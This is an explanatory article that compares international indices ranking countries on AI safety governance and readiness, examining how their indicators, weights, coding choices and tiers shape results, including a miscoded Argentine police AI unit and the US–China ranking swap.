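# Ranking countries on AI safety governance: criteria, maturity tiers and limits

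## What is ranked and how a ranking is made

AI safety governance is the laws, policies, institutions and guidelines a government uses to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several research institutes, consultancies and advocacy groups score countries on how far this work has progressed, or on a related quality such as readiness to use AI. Most publish a ranking, and some also sort countries into tiers, which are groups with scores or features in the same band. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published eight editions of its index. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington policy group, has issued a report every year since 2021. Its fifth report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), covers 80 countries.

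China's position depends on the ranking. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025) ranked China third of 40 countries with 72.7 points out of 100, behind the United States (76.0) and the United Kingdom (74.6). Five months later, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which also scored 40 countries, ranked China first. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led both projects.

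The two results are compatible because the indices measure different things. The February index is about safety, so a country scores higher for having a public institute that tests advanced AI systems, for publishing safety research and for joining safety summits. AGILE covers AI governance in general. A quarter of its score is for the level of AI development, including private investment and newly funded companies, and another part is for public attitudes to AI. China's position differs again in other indices. It is eighth of 195 countries in the latest Oxford Insights index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* discusses an index focused on human rights, in which China is fifth within Asia, with 43.58 points.

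### What the words cover

AI safety has no settled meaning. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) call it a "nebulous concept" in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a report for the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia. They distinguish it from AI security, which they define as protecting AI systems against outside threats such as cyberattacks. They define AI safety more broadly, as designing, deploying, controlling and using AI systems so that they do no unintended harm. This includes technical reliability as well as fairness, transparency and accountability, which other writers place under "responsible AI". They add that the term is not neutral, since people interpret it differently in different technical, cultural and geopolitical settings. Their working definition suits policy analysis and stresses institutional readiness, risk management and development goals.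 An assessor worried mainly about losing control of very advanced systems would choose a different definition.

Their definition of AI safety governance covers binding law (hard law) and voluntary guidelines or principles (soft law), but not measures with an economic purpose, such as subsidies to attract AI developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead divides responsible AI into three layers. Safety is one of several items in the middle layer, and governance and enforcement form a layer of their own.

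"AI governance" usually means more than safety. Zeng's team built AGILE on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", so the score includes development. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a funder of the human-rights index, defines responsible AI as the design, development, deployment and governance of AI in a way that respects and protects all human rights.

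Readiness means having the institutions, skills and infrastructure to use or govern AI. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) distinguishes readiness, the capacity to adopt AI now, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt when AI disrupts jobs and institutions. Maturity is how far a country's policy has developed along a scale that the assessor sets. It does not measure how well the policy works.

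These definitions determine which facts earn points. Private investment in AI counts in AGILE but would be irrelevant to Chua and colleagues. Protection for workers counts in the human-rights index, and patents on AI safety count in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. A publisher can also change its own definition. Oxford Insights used to ask how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues asked more broadly to what extent a government can harness AI to benefit the public, using 69 indicators to answer. China rose from 23rd to eighth between the two editions. Iida and colleagues link the rise to growing evidence of Chinese capability, but because the question and the set of indicators also changed, the rise is not a clean measure of one year's progress.

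Differences in what rankings set out to measure explain only part of their disagreement. Levy Yeyati compared seven AI indices and found an average correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would mean that countries' scores rise and fall together exactly. China's best and worst ranks among the seven were 31 places apart. When Levy Yeyati compared only the parts of six indices that deal with innovation and research, the average correlation was still no higher than 0.58. To explain the considerable disagreement that remains when assessors set out to measure much the same thing, one has to look at how they construct their scores.

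### From a concept to a rank

A composite index combines many indicators, each measuring a single item, into one score. The 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission compares building an index to building a mathematical model, which depends more on craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives the usual order of work: define the concept, choose indicators, collect and repair the data, convert everything to a common scale, set weights, combine the indicators, and test the result. One AGILE indicator, whether a country has a national AI law, illustrates these steps.

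**Concept and indicator.** AGILE groups its 43 indicators into 17 dimensions, and the dimensions into four pillars. The law belongs to the dimension on legislation, within the pillar on governance instruments. The other two indicators in that dimension cover laws on particular uses of AI, such as autonomous driving, and data protection laws that bear on AI.

**Data collection.** Zeng and colleagues searched publicly available documents for laws, with a cut-off of March 2025. Some values are missing for statistics, though not usually for yes-or-no items like this one. The team fills these gaps with estimates (imputation). If it has the previous year's figure, it multiplies that by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise, it bases the estimate on the country's other scores.

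**Coding** converts a country's legal situation into a number. A comprehensive national AI law in force earns 100 points, a law in preparation earns 50, and having neither earns 0. A plan without a public draft also earns 0, which is Indonesia's score. South Korea gets 50 because its law had passed but was not yet in force at the cut-off. A regional law counts as national where a country applies it, so European Union members can score through the EU's AI Act.

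The law must also be specifically about AI, so AGILE normally excludes general cybersecurity laws. The *Global Index for AI Safety* includes them, and its list of national laws relating to AI safety contains Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 and Thailand's Cybersecurity Act. The same statute can therefore earn a country credit in the February *Global Index* and none in the July AGILE. An indicator is valid if it measures what it is labelled as measuring, and a general cybersecurity law is weak evidence of a policy on AI safety.

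The coding of the United States is hard to follow even within AGILE. In the scoring rules, Zeng and colleagues use the country as an example of one with comprehensive AI law in force and more in preparation, which earns 100. But in their findings, they attribute its fall to second place mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, and say the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, lowered an indicator score. The two passages are difficult to reconcile if they concern the same item.

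**Normalisation.** Numbers of patents and percentages of survey answers cannot simply be averaged, so index builders first convert them to a common scale. AGILE's basic formula is

score = 25 × (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* + 50

where *x* is the country's value, *μ* the mean of all countries and *σ* the spread. (Zeng and colleagues call *σ* the variance, but the formula works as a standard score only with the standard deviation.) An average country gets 50 and a country one standard deviation above average gets 75. Anything beyond two standard deviations stops at 0 or 100. The law item is already on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team averages items of this kind without standardising them further.

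**Weighting and aggregation.** Zeng and colleagues take plain averages at every level: indicators within a dimension, dimensions within a pillar, then the four pillars. This gives each indicator a fixed weight. The indicator for a comprehensive AI law is one of three in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, which is one of four, so its share of the total is 1/3 × 1/7 × 1/4, or 1/84. A country that passes such a law after having no draft adds about 1.2 points to its total. If the United States had dropped from 100 to 50 on this indicator, its total would have fallen by 0.6 of a point.

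In AGILE, the number of recorded AI incidents carries an eighth of the total weight, more than ten times as much as legislation, because it is the only indicator in its dimension and that dimension is one of only two in its pillar. The ratio follows from how many indicators share a heading, so it may not reflect a judgment that incidents matter that much more. The European Commission guide recommends at least three indicators per dimension, but several of AGILE's dimensions have only one.

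Averaging also lets a country without a law make up the points with research papers or open-source code. A geometric average, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, penalises a very low score more heavily.

Finally, Zeng and colleagues rank the countries by total score and place those above 60 in Tier 1, those between 50 and 60 in Tier 2, and the rest in Tier 3.

### Documents, capacity, enforcement, outcomes

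The law indicator records that a document exists, but a country may have the document and no agency able to apply it, or an agency that never opens a case. Assessors can look for a document, an institution's capacity to act on it, enforcement, or a change in harm to people. Evidence gets scarcer in that order, and most indicators from official records cover the earlier items.

The labels can mislead. One AGILE indicator is whether a national AI strategy "has implementation plans". Zeng and colleagues assess this by checking the strategy for measurable targets or specific actions, so the indicator still measures the content of a document. Another is whether the country has set up or designated an AI governance body. That is closer to measuring capacity, but a body can exist without staff, money or powers. AGILE's fourth pillar is called "AI Governance Effectiveness", but its indicators, which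 include public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers and the number of open models released, don't show whether a rule has reduced harm.

To assess enforcement, an assessor needs someone to find out what happened after a rule was adopted. The second edition of the human-rights index, the Global Index on Responsible AI, partly addresses this by scoring a framework's existence and its implementation separately. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% in countries of the Global South. If those figures are roughly right, an index that counts documents gives credit for many rules that may have had no effect so far. However, implementation here includes budgets, consultations and new institutions as well as oversight, so it partly measures capacity. People who promote rankings also recognise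 the gap between adoption and enforcement. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), which praises AGILE, some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement.

Incident counts are the closest either of Zeng's indices comes to measuring outcomes, and both indices score a country lower for a high count. But counts rise with AI use and press attention as well as with harm. The *Global Index for AI Safety* reports that incidents in the OECD's monitor grew almost 22-fold between 2022 and 2024, as generative AI spread. Crediting a policy with a change in harm would require figures from before and after the policy, and some estimate of what would have happened without it.

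### Two ways of making a tier

AGILE divides countries into tiers by total score. Countries scoring 59.9 and 60.1 fall into different tiers despite having no practical difference between them, while two countries in the same tier may have earned their points for different things. The totals are also partly relative, since normalisation compares each country with the sample average. A country can move towards a lower tier because others improved or because the assessor added new countries, as Zeng and colleagues did when they expanded the sample from 14 countries to 40.

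Chua and colleagues describe six Southeast Asian countries as "relatively more mature" without using scores. The grounds are that each has published a national AI strategy and either has a comprehensive soft-law framework or is "close to adopting" one. Readers can check this directly, and a country cannot make up for a missing strategy by producing many research papers. But people can disagree about what counts as "close to adopting" and whether a strategy and a framework are the features that matter. Even so, the criteria make clear what a country has to do to change group.

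### The main assessments

| Assessment | Publisher | Year | Countries | Main evidence | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Center for Long-term AI and Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2025 | 40 | Public records and statistics | No |
| AGILE Index 2025, by Zeng and colleagues | The same, with other Beijing institutes | 2025 | 40 | Public records, statistics and opinion surveys | Yes, from scores |
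| Government AI Readiness Index, by Iida and colleagues | Oxford Insights | 2026 | 195 | Public records and statistics | No |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition | Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 | 135 | Country experts | No |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | CAIDP | 2025 | 80 | Policy reviewers | Yes |
| Southeast Asian review, by Chua and colleagues | Brookings and AI Safety Asia | 2025 | 11 | Expert roundtables and desk research | Yes, from described features |

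Governments also assess themselves. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural and scientific agency, has a readiness questionnaire that Indonesia and the Philippines have used, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a scoring method with its own tiers. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists more indices, including the International Monetary Fund's and one for Latin America.

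## An index of AI safety built from public records

The *Global Index for AI Safety* relies almost entirely on public records. Zeng's team took published statistics, searched databases of papers and patents, checked lists of signatories, and looked up laws and institutions in what they call a "public information survey". This makes the index easy to repeat and fairly easy to check. But someone had to decide whether each body or statute was really about AI safety, and several of those decisions look wrong.

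The team released the index on 7 February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *AGILE Index on Global AI Safety Readiness* preserves a March 2026 copy of the publisher's web page, which still has that first edition, so there seems to have been no second one by then. A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's city government paid for the work. The index ranks the United States and the United Kingdom ahead of China, though its production by Chinese institutes with public money may make readers suspect bias.

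### Six pillars and twelve dimensions

| Pillar | Dimensions | Source | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | Global Cybersecurity Index of the UN's telecommunications agency; OECD incident monitor | Good cybersecurity raises the score, incidents lower it |
| National institutions | A national AI safety institute, network, lab or consortium | Search of public information | Credit for having one |
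| Governance instruments | Laws relating to AI safety; technical and policy frameworks | Search of public information | Credit for having each |
| Research | Papers on AI safety; patents on AI safety | DBLP, a computer science database; World Intellectual Property Organization data | Keyword matches |
| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society | Records of ten initiatives | Number joined, then normalised |
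| Existential safety | Government; industry | Government strategies; grades for AI companies | 60% government, 40% industry |

Incident and participation counts are very high for a few countries and low for most, so ordinary standard scores would bunch the countries with low counts together. Zeng's team instead standardises all the values, removes a slice of the scores, standardises what remains, and repeats this until it has four quartiles. This makes small differences at the low end visible, but one point near the top of the scale no longer represents the same number of incidents as one point near the bottom.

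For the research pillar, the team took its search terms from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a synthesis of research on advanced AI that the British government had published nine days earlier, and used the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 to help with the list. The resulting categories are broad, and include privacy, bias and cyber-physical security as well as the control of AI agents. China has 9,521 papers and the United States 9,319, together more than half of the total. As a share of a country's own AI research, safety is highest in Singapore (9.1%), Saudi Arabia (8.3%) and the United Arab Emirates (7.7%). (Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* gives the 8.3% as the kingdom's share of the world's safety research. Its 217 papers are in fact about 0.7% of the 40-country total.)

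Zeng and colleagues have not published the weights of the pillars or the number of points an institution or a law earns. They built the index within the AGILE framework, which averages its pillars, so the calculations below assume equal weights for the pillars and for the two dimensions within the instruments pillar. On that assumption, a national institution can add a sixth of the total, or 16.7 points, because it is the only item in its pillar, and a law can add half as much.

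### The scores

Zeng's team states that the assessment is meant to help governments recognise their own deficiencies and learn from each other, and that it "does not seek to categorize countries as either paragons or laggards". The team nevertheless published an ordered chart with scores to one decimal place. The table combines those scores with the team's lists of institutions, instruments and initiatives.

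| Rank | Country | Score | Institution | Instruments | Initiatives (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 76.0 | Yes | Law and framework | 10 |
| 2 | United Kingdom | 74.6 | Yes | Law and framework | 9 |
| 3 | China | 72.7 | Yes | Law and framework | 7 |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.3 | Yes | Law and framework | 7 |
| 5 | Japan | 66.6 | Yes | Law and framework | 6 |
| 6 | Singapore | 65.1 | Yes | Law and framework | 8 |
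| 7 | Canada | 60.1 | Yes | Law | 9 |
| 8 | France | 54.5 | Yes | Framework | 7 |
| 9 | Germany | 49.4 | No | Law and framework | 5 |
| 10 | Australia | 49.3 | No | Law and framework | 4 |
| 11 | Saudi Arabia | 43.9 | No | Law and framework | 2 |
| 12 | Netherlands | 40.2 | No | Framework | 5 |
| 13 | Argentina | 27.9 | Yes | None | 0 |
| 14 | Italy | 27.7 | No | None | 4 |
| 15 | India | 27.5 | No | None | 3 |
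| 16 | Russia | 27.4 | No | Law | 1 |
| 17 | Switzerland | 26.9 | No | None | 5 |
| 18 | Türkiye | 26.8 | No | None | 2 |
| 19 | United Arab Emirates | 26.4 | No | None | 3 |
| 20 | Brazil | 26.0 | No | None | 2 |
| 21 | New Zealand | 25.9 | No | Framework | 1 |
| 22 | Malaysia | 25.8 | No | Law | 0 |
| 23 | Israel | 25.0 | No | None | 3 |
| 24 | South Africa | 24.9 | No | Law | 1 |
| 25 | Spain | 24.3 | No | None | 3 |
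| 26 | Indonesia | 23.9 | No | None | 2 |
| 27 | Thailand | 22.9 | No | Law | 0 |
| 28 | Norway | 22.8 | No | None | 1 |
| 29 | Ireland | 22.4 | No | None | 3 |
| 30 | Chile | 22.1 | No | None | 3 |
| 31 | Sweden | 21.9 | No | None | 1 |
| 32 | Portugal | 21.2 | No | None | 1 |
| 33 | Mexico | 21.1 | No | None | 1 |
| 34 | Finland | 20.0 | No | None | 1 |
| 35 | Colombia | 19.6 | No | None | 1 |
| 36 | Poland | 19.5 | No | None | 1 |
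| 37 | Denmark | 19.1 | No | None | 0 |
| 38 | Hungary | 19.0 | No | None | 1 |
| 39 | Belgium | 17.1 | No | None | 1 |
| 40 | Peru | 15.8 | No | None | 0 |

Zeng's team concludes that developed countries are generally better prepared. That is true at the top of the ranking, but Belgium, Denmark and Finland are all in the bottom seven, below Indonesia and Thailand. A country's rank is more closely related to whether it has a national AI safety institution than to its wealth. The team credited nine countries with such an institution, and eight of them hold the first eight places. The other is Argentina, which has the highest score among the 28 countries between 15.8 and 27.9 points.

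The sample includes only four Southeast Asian countries. Singapore earned credit for a designated safety institute, a cybersecurity bill and AI Verify, a testing framework. Malaysia and Thailand each have a cybersecurity law but no recorded participation in the ten initiatives. Indonesia has no listed instrument but joined two of the initiatives.

### Laws that are mostly about something else

According to the index, 17 of the 40 countries have a law or framework related to AI safety, and nine have both. The main text and appendix agree on the total of nine but differ on which countries qualify. The main text includes New Zealand, while the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and both a law and a framework for Singapore. The table above follows the appendix.

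Zeng's team acknowledges that most of the laws deal mainly with cybersecurity and information security. The entry for the United States is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. The entries for Australia and the United Kingdom are their online safety acts, which deal with harmful content. Some entries are only bills, including Canada's C-26 and South Korea's National Cyber Security Bill. The technical framework listed for Saudi Arabia is a link to SaifCheck, apparently a commercial compliance service. The governance environment pillar already contains a cybersecurity index, so a country with strong cybersecurity policy can earn points for it twice.

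The omissions matter more. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, had been in force for six months when the index appeared, but the appendix does not list it for any of the 13 EU members in the sample. It credits Germany for an IT security law and lists no law for the other twelve. It also omits South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024. Zeng and colleagues recorded both statutes in AGILE five months later. If the February index had given the AI Act full marks, France would have gained about 8.3 points and passed Canada. For most countries in the sample, the law dimension therefore gives little information about whether they regulate AI.

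### What counted as an institution

The institutions on the list vary widely. The American and British AI safety institutes, which date from November 2023, were public bodies for testing advanced models. Singapore designated an existing university centre. France's entry is based on an agreement between a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory to set up an evaluation programme. China's entry is a network, which the index dates to September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that what appears to be the same body launched in February 2025, the month the index came out. It describes the body as China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes abroad.

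The European Commission's AI Office appears in the index's timeline, but EU members get no credit for it. If Germany had received full marks for a share in that office, its total would have risen to about 66 and its rank from ninth to sixth.

### Argentina's crime-prediction unit

Argentina's entry is the Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad. The index translates this as the "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security" and cites it as an example of the different ways countries build institutions for AI safety research. The Spanish word *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, which may explain why the unit was included. But the team's source for the entry is an Argentine government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime.

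Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), the order that created the unit, defines its mission as using AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. The unit's eleven functions include patrolling social media and the dark web, running facial recognition on live camera footage, building profiles of suspects, flying surveillance drones and predicting future crimes from historical data. None involves testing AI systems or studying their risks. The closest is detecting cyberattacks, for which the unit would use AI rather than study it. The unit sits within the ministry's cybercrime directorate, draws its members from the police and federal security forces, and has no new budget.

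At the time, Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina goes Minority Report with new AI security unit* quoted the ministry's promise to predict crimes and described concerns about surveillance and biased software. According to Biometric Update's *Argentina’s plan to fight crime with AI draws concerns from rights groups*, civil rights groups pointed to Argentina's record of spying on its citizens.

In *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024), a freedom-of-information request, the Argentine human rights group CELS, Amnesty International Argentina and five other organisations then asked the ministry who would audit the unit's systems, whether a human would review their output, and whether anyone had studied them for bias. They also asked whether the ministry had considered the EU AI Act's ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone. Biasi, Schlotthauer and colleagues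 (2024), a group of opposition deputies, introduced a bill to annul the order. These critics thought the unit's use of AI needed oversight, while the index credited Argentina for the unit under AI safety.

The unit does not meet the index's own criterion for this pillar, which is an institutional basis for "assessing and addressing AI safety risks". Even if the index treats safety and security as a single field, that does not justify the entry, because AI security in Chua and colleagues' sense means protecting AI systems, and the order does not give the unit that job either.

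How much did the entry add? If pillars have equal weight and the unit earned full marks, removing it takes away 100/6 points:

27.9 − 16.7 = 11.2

Argentina would fall from 13th to last, with a score well below Peru's 15.8. If the unit earned only half marks, Argentina would lose 8.3 points and end up with 19.6, around 35th. It would come last if the unit earned more than about 73 marks out of 100.

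Denmark and Peru provide a rough check. Like Argentina, neither has a listed instrument, a recorded initiative or a graded AI company, so their totals (19.1 and 15.8) should come almost entirely from cybersecurity, incidents and research. Without the unit, Argentina's total would be close to Denmark's under the half-marks assumption and below both countries' under the full-marks one, so the half-marks figure may be more realistic. In either case, correcting the error would move Argentina's neighbours in the table up by only one place each, but it would move Argentina from the top of the lower group to near the bottom.

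### Ten initiatives

The participation pillar counts how many of ten international initiatives a country took part in. Five are for governments:

- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit in 2023
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in 2024
- the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action, both from summits on military AI
- the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024

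The others cover companies, academics and civil society. They are the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

The United States has all ten ticks. Canada and the United Kingdom have nine each, and Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand have none. Anyone can verify these facts, which is the main attraction of such an indicator. But ticks can mean very different things, because governments decide whether to sign a declaration, while the Statement on AI Risk is an open letter signed by individuals. That letter is the only tick for ten countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa, so their participation scores don't reflect anything their governments did.

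Some of the credit also overlaps with other pillars. Eight countries have a tick for the meeting of safety institutes, and seven of them also earned points for having an institution. A government can thus score once for setting up an institute and again when its staff attend a meeting of institutes.

The choice of initiatives strongly affects which countries look cooperative. In AGILE, Zeng and colleagues used a longer list that includes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's Global Digital Compact. All 40 countries had taken part in at least one initiative on that list, and France, Japan and South Korea led. The United States, which had a perfect record in the February index, was one of two countries that had not signed the UNESCO text.

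The focus of summits can also change. The Paris AI Action Summit opened three days after the safety index came out. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a marked shift there from safety towards the adoption of AI. *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom, first and second in the index, did not sign the final declaration. An edition of the index that included Paris would have lowered both countries' scores, though it is hard to say whether refusing to sign a text on "inclusive and responsible" AI is evidence of a weaker safety policy. The count also does not measure whether countries kept their promises after signing.

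### The existential safety pillar

Few national indices try to score preparation for existential risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe. Zeng's team gives it a whole pillar. Whether a government has a strategy determines 60% of that pillar's score, and the team found no strategy in any of the 40 countries. With equal pillar weights, this lowers every country's total by ten points and leaves the ranking unchanged. The result is useful as a finding about governments in general, but it is difficult to check because the team has not published what a strategy would have to contain.

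The remaining 40% comes from grades for AI companies, so the order of countries in this pillar depends on companies alone. A panel of experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave the grades for the 2024 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. This is the only part of the country index that uses outside experts' judgments of performance.

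Only six companies had grades for existential safety strategy. Anthropic received a D+, OpenAI a D−, and xAI and Meta each an F; the index counts all four for the United States. It counts Google DeepMind's D for the United Kingdom and Zhipu AI's F for China. The other 37 countries had no graded company, so they presumably scored zero on this measure, whatever their governments had done.

Zeng's team does not explain how it converted letter grades into points. If it used American grade points, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged each country's companies, the United States would score 0.5, the United Kingdom 1.0 and China 0. This would add about 0.8 points to the American total and 1.6 to the British one. The United Kingdom would rank first in this pillar because of a single D for an American-owned laboratory in London. These additions are small, but only 1.4 points separate the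 top two countries in the whole index.

The Future of Life Institute has since updated the company grades. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F. Those six include Mistral, so France would now have a graded company but gain no points. If Zeng's team reran its index with these grades and the same four American companies, the United States would gain about 0.2 of a point. Over the same period, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds.

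## Broader governance and readiness indices

A national safety institution can account for a sixth of a country's total score in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. No single safety measure counts for that much in the broader indices, which assess how well a country governs AI in general or how ready its government is to use it. They also count supercomputers, private investment, online public services and, in one case, renewable power, so a country can rank near the top with a fairly limited safety policy.

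### AGILE and its principle

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators. The 2025 edition scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. There seems to be no 2026 edition, and a rival index from Fudan University in Shanghai still used the 2025 edition for comparison in July 2026.

| Pillar | Dimensions | Indicators | What it covers |
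|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 3 | 9 | Research, patents and large AI systems; data centres and supercomputers; investment and new companies |
| AI governance environment | 2 | 4 | Recorded AI incidents; general quality of government, digital and sustainable development |
| AI governance instruments | 7 | 13 | Strategy, governance body, principles, impact assessment, standards, legislation, international engagement |
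| AI governance effectiveness | 5 | 17 | Public understanding and acceptance, inclusion, openness, governance research |

Countries' scores vary most on the development pillar (9.2 to 94.2) and the instruments pillar (10.7 to 99.9). Scores vary much less on the other two pillars, so those pillars affect the final ranking less, even though all four have the same weight.

AGILE is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its AI development, but its total score does not measure whether it does. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 50 for instruments, another scores 50 and 90, and they are equal on everything else. Their totals are identical, although by the index's principle only the first has a problem, because its AI is advanced and its rules are weaker. Readers have to compare the pillar scores to see the mismatch.

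### Coding strategies and laws

The strategy dimension has four yes-or-no indicators: whether the country has published a national AI strategy, and whether that strategy contains concrete targets or actions, covers training, and addresses ethics. If a country has several strategies, Zeng and colleagues normally assess the latest or most representative one. To receive the training points, a strategy must deal with workforce skills, public awareness or student enrolment, so a passing reference to talent is not enough.

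All 40 countries earned full marks for having a strategy, including South Africa, which had none in the previous edition. The indicator adds the same 0.9 points to every total, so it does not affect the ranking. The scoring also depends on a generous reading of "AI strategy". Switzerland, for example, earned full marks for a general digital strategy that its government updates every year. Oxford Insights gives Switzerland only 39 out of 100 for policy capacity, a pillar that includes having a clear national vision for AI, while most other rich European countries score above 65.

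Countries can score 100, 50 or 0 for comprehensive AI laws. Zeng and colleagues count 26 countries that have such a law or are drafting one. They also find 11 countries with national rules on a particular use of AI, mostly autonomous driving or generative AI, and 24 with data protection laws relevant to AI.

A three-step scale is coarse for a process that takes years. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares countries outside the two AI superpowers, uses six steps: none, indicated, pending, adopted, partly enforced and fully enforced. The table applies both scales to the same three cases as they stood in March 2025, with scores on the six-step scale multiplied by ten.

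| Legal position in March 2025 | AGILE | Six-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, but only some provisions apply | 100 | 80 |
| South Korea: law passed, not yet in force | 50 | 60 |
| Indonesia: plan without a public draft | 0 | 20 |

AGILE scores the EU and South Korea 50 points apart, while the finer scale scores them 20 points apart. The smaller gap seems fairer because, although the EU's bans on certain uses of AI applied by March 2025, Iida and colleagues describe how the rules for general-purpose models began only that August and most of those for high-risk systems were still to come. Indonesia's score of 0 has some merit, however, because governments often announce laws that never appear, and an assessor can check a draft law more easily than a plan to write one.

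### When a regional law counts as national

AGILE counts a regional law as national wherever a country applies it, so EU members get full marks for the AI Act. The same team left the act out of the February safety index, where it would have been worth about 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 in AGILE.

Either approach is reasonable. The AI Act binds companies in Hungary and protects people there just as a Hungarian law would. But full marks for Hungary don't reflect what its own government has done, and the indicator cannot distinguish one EU member from another. A member could also be counted twice, once for the EU's law and once for its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* avoids this by taking only the higher of the two scores. AGILE also avoids it in practice because the indicator stops at 100, so France gains nothing extra for drafting its own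 law.

The rule is harder to defend in borderline cases such as Norway, which Zeng and colleagues include among the countries enforcing the AI Act. Norway is outside the EU, and an EU regulation takes effect there only after a separate decision adds it to the European Economic Area agreement. No such decision had been made for the AI Act by the cut-off date.

AGILE gives countries no credit for laws below the national level. California passed a law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and Iida and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind in the United States. It requires developers to monitor risks and be transparent about them, and it protects whistleblowers. Several of the world's leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, yet under AGILE's rules the law would not raise the American score in a future edition. This exclusion matters more as states take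 a larger role in American AI policy. Stanford HAI finds that federal policy has shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills.

### Tiers and types

China, the United States and Germany are in AGILE's Tier 1 (above 60 points). The Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden are among those in Tier 2 (50 to 60), and countries below 50 are in Tier 3.

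Zeng and colleagues also divide the countries into four types according to the pattern of their pillar scores:

- All-round Leaders, such as the United States, Singapore, China and the United Kingdom, score well on all four pillars.
- Governance Overachievers, such as France, South Korea and Canada, have a strong governance environment and strong instruments but are weaker on development and effectiveness.
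- Governance Shortfallers, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, have advanced further in AI than in governing it.
- Foundation Seekers, such as India and South Africa, score lower on every pillar, especially development and instruments.

The types are more useful to a government than the tiers because they show what kind of weakness it has. They are also closer to AGILE's founding principle, since a Governance Shortfaller is a country whose rules have not kept up with its technology. But some readers will reject the judgment in the names. "Overachiever" suggests that France governs AI more than it needs to, but a country that imports most of its AI may have good reason to regulate early. The boundaries between types are also less precise than those between tiers, because the team describes the types in words and gives no cut-off scores.

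### How China and the United States changed places

The United States ranked first and China second in the 2024 edition, and they swapped places in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to more lenient policy, citing the repeal of Executive Order 14110, and credit China with "more consistent and stable AI governance policies".

Executive orders count as law under AGILE's rules, but President Trump repealed this one in January 2025, two months before the cut-off, so the US score should have fallen from 100 to 50. Zeng and colleagues still give the United States as an example of a country scoring 100 in their scoring rules. They may have another binding act in mind, or the example may date from when the order was in force.

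Even if the US score on this indicator did fall to 50, its overall score would drop by only 0.6 of a point, too little to explain why China overtook it. According to *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, a repost of a China Daily story, the United States scored just above 70 in 2024 and China 68.5, a gap of at least 1.5 points. Losing all 100 points on the indicator would have lowered the US total by 1.2 and still left it ahead, if nothing else had changed. China did not overtake the United States on this indicator either. Zeng and colleagues list China among the countries still drafting a comprehensive law, which earns 50, so the repeal at most brought the two level.

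Something else must have contributed. The United States may also have lost points on other instruments because of the repeal. Governance bodies, principles, impact assessment and standards are each scored as a separate dimension with a single indicator, so losing full marks on any one of them would lower the country's score by 3.6 points. That would be more than enough to reverse the order, but Zeng and colleagues do not report such a loss.

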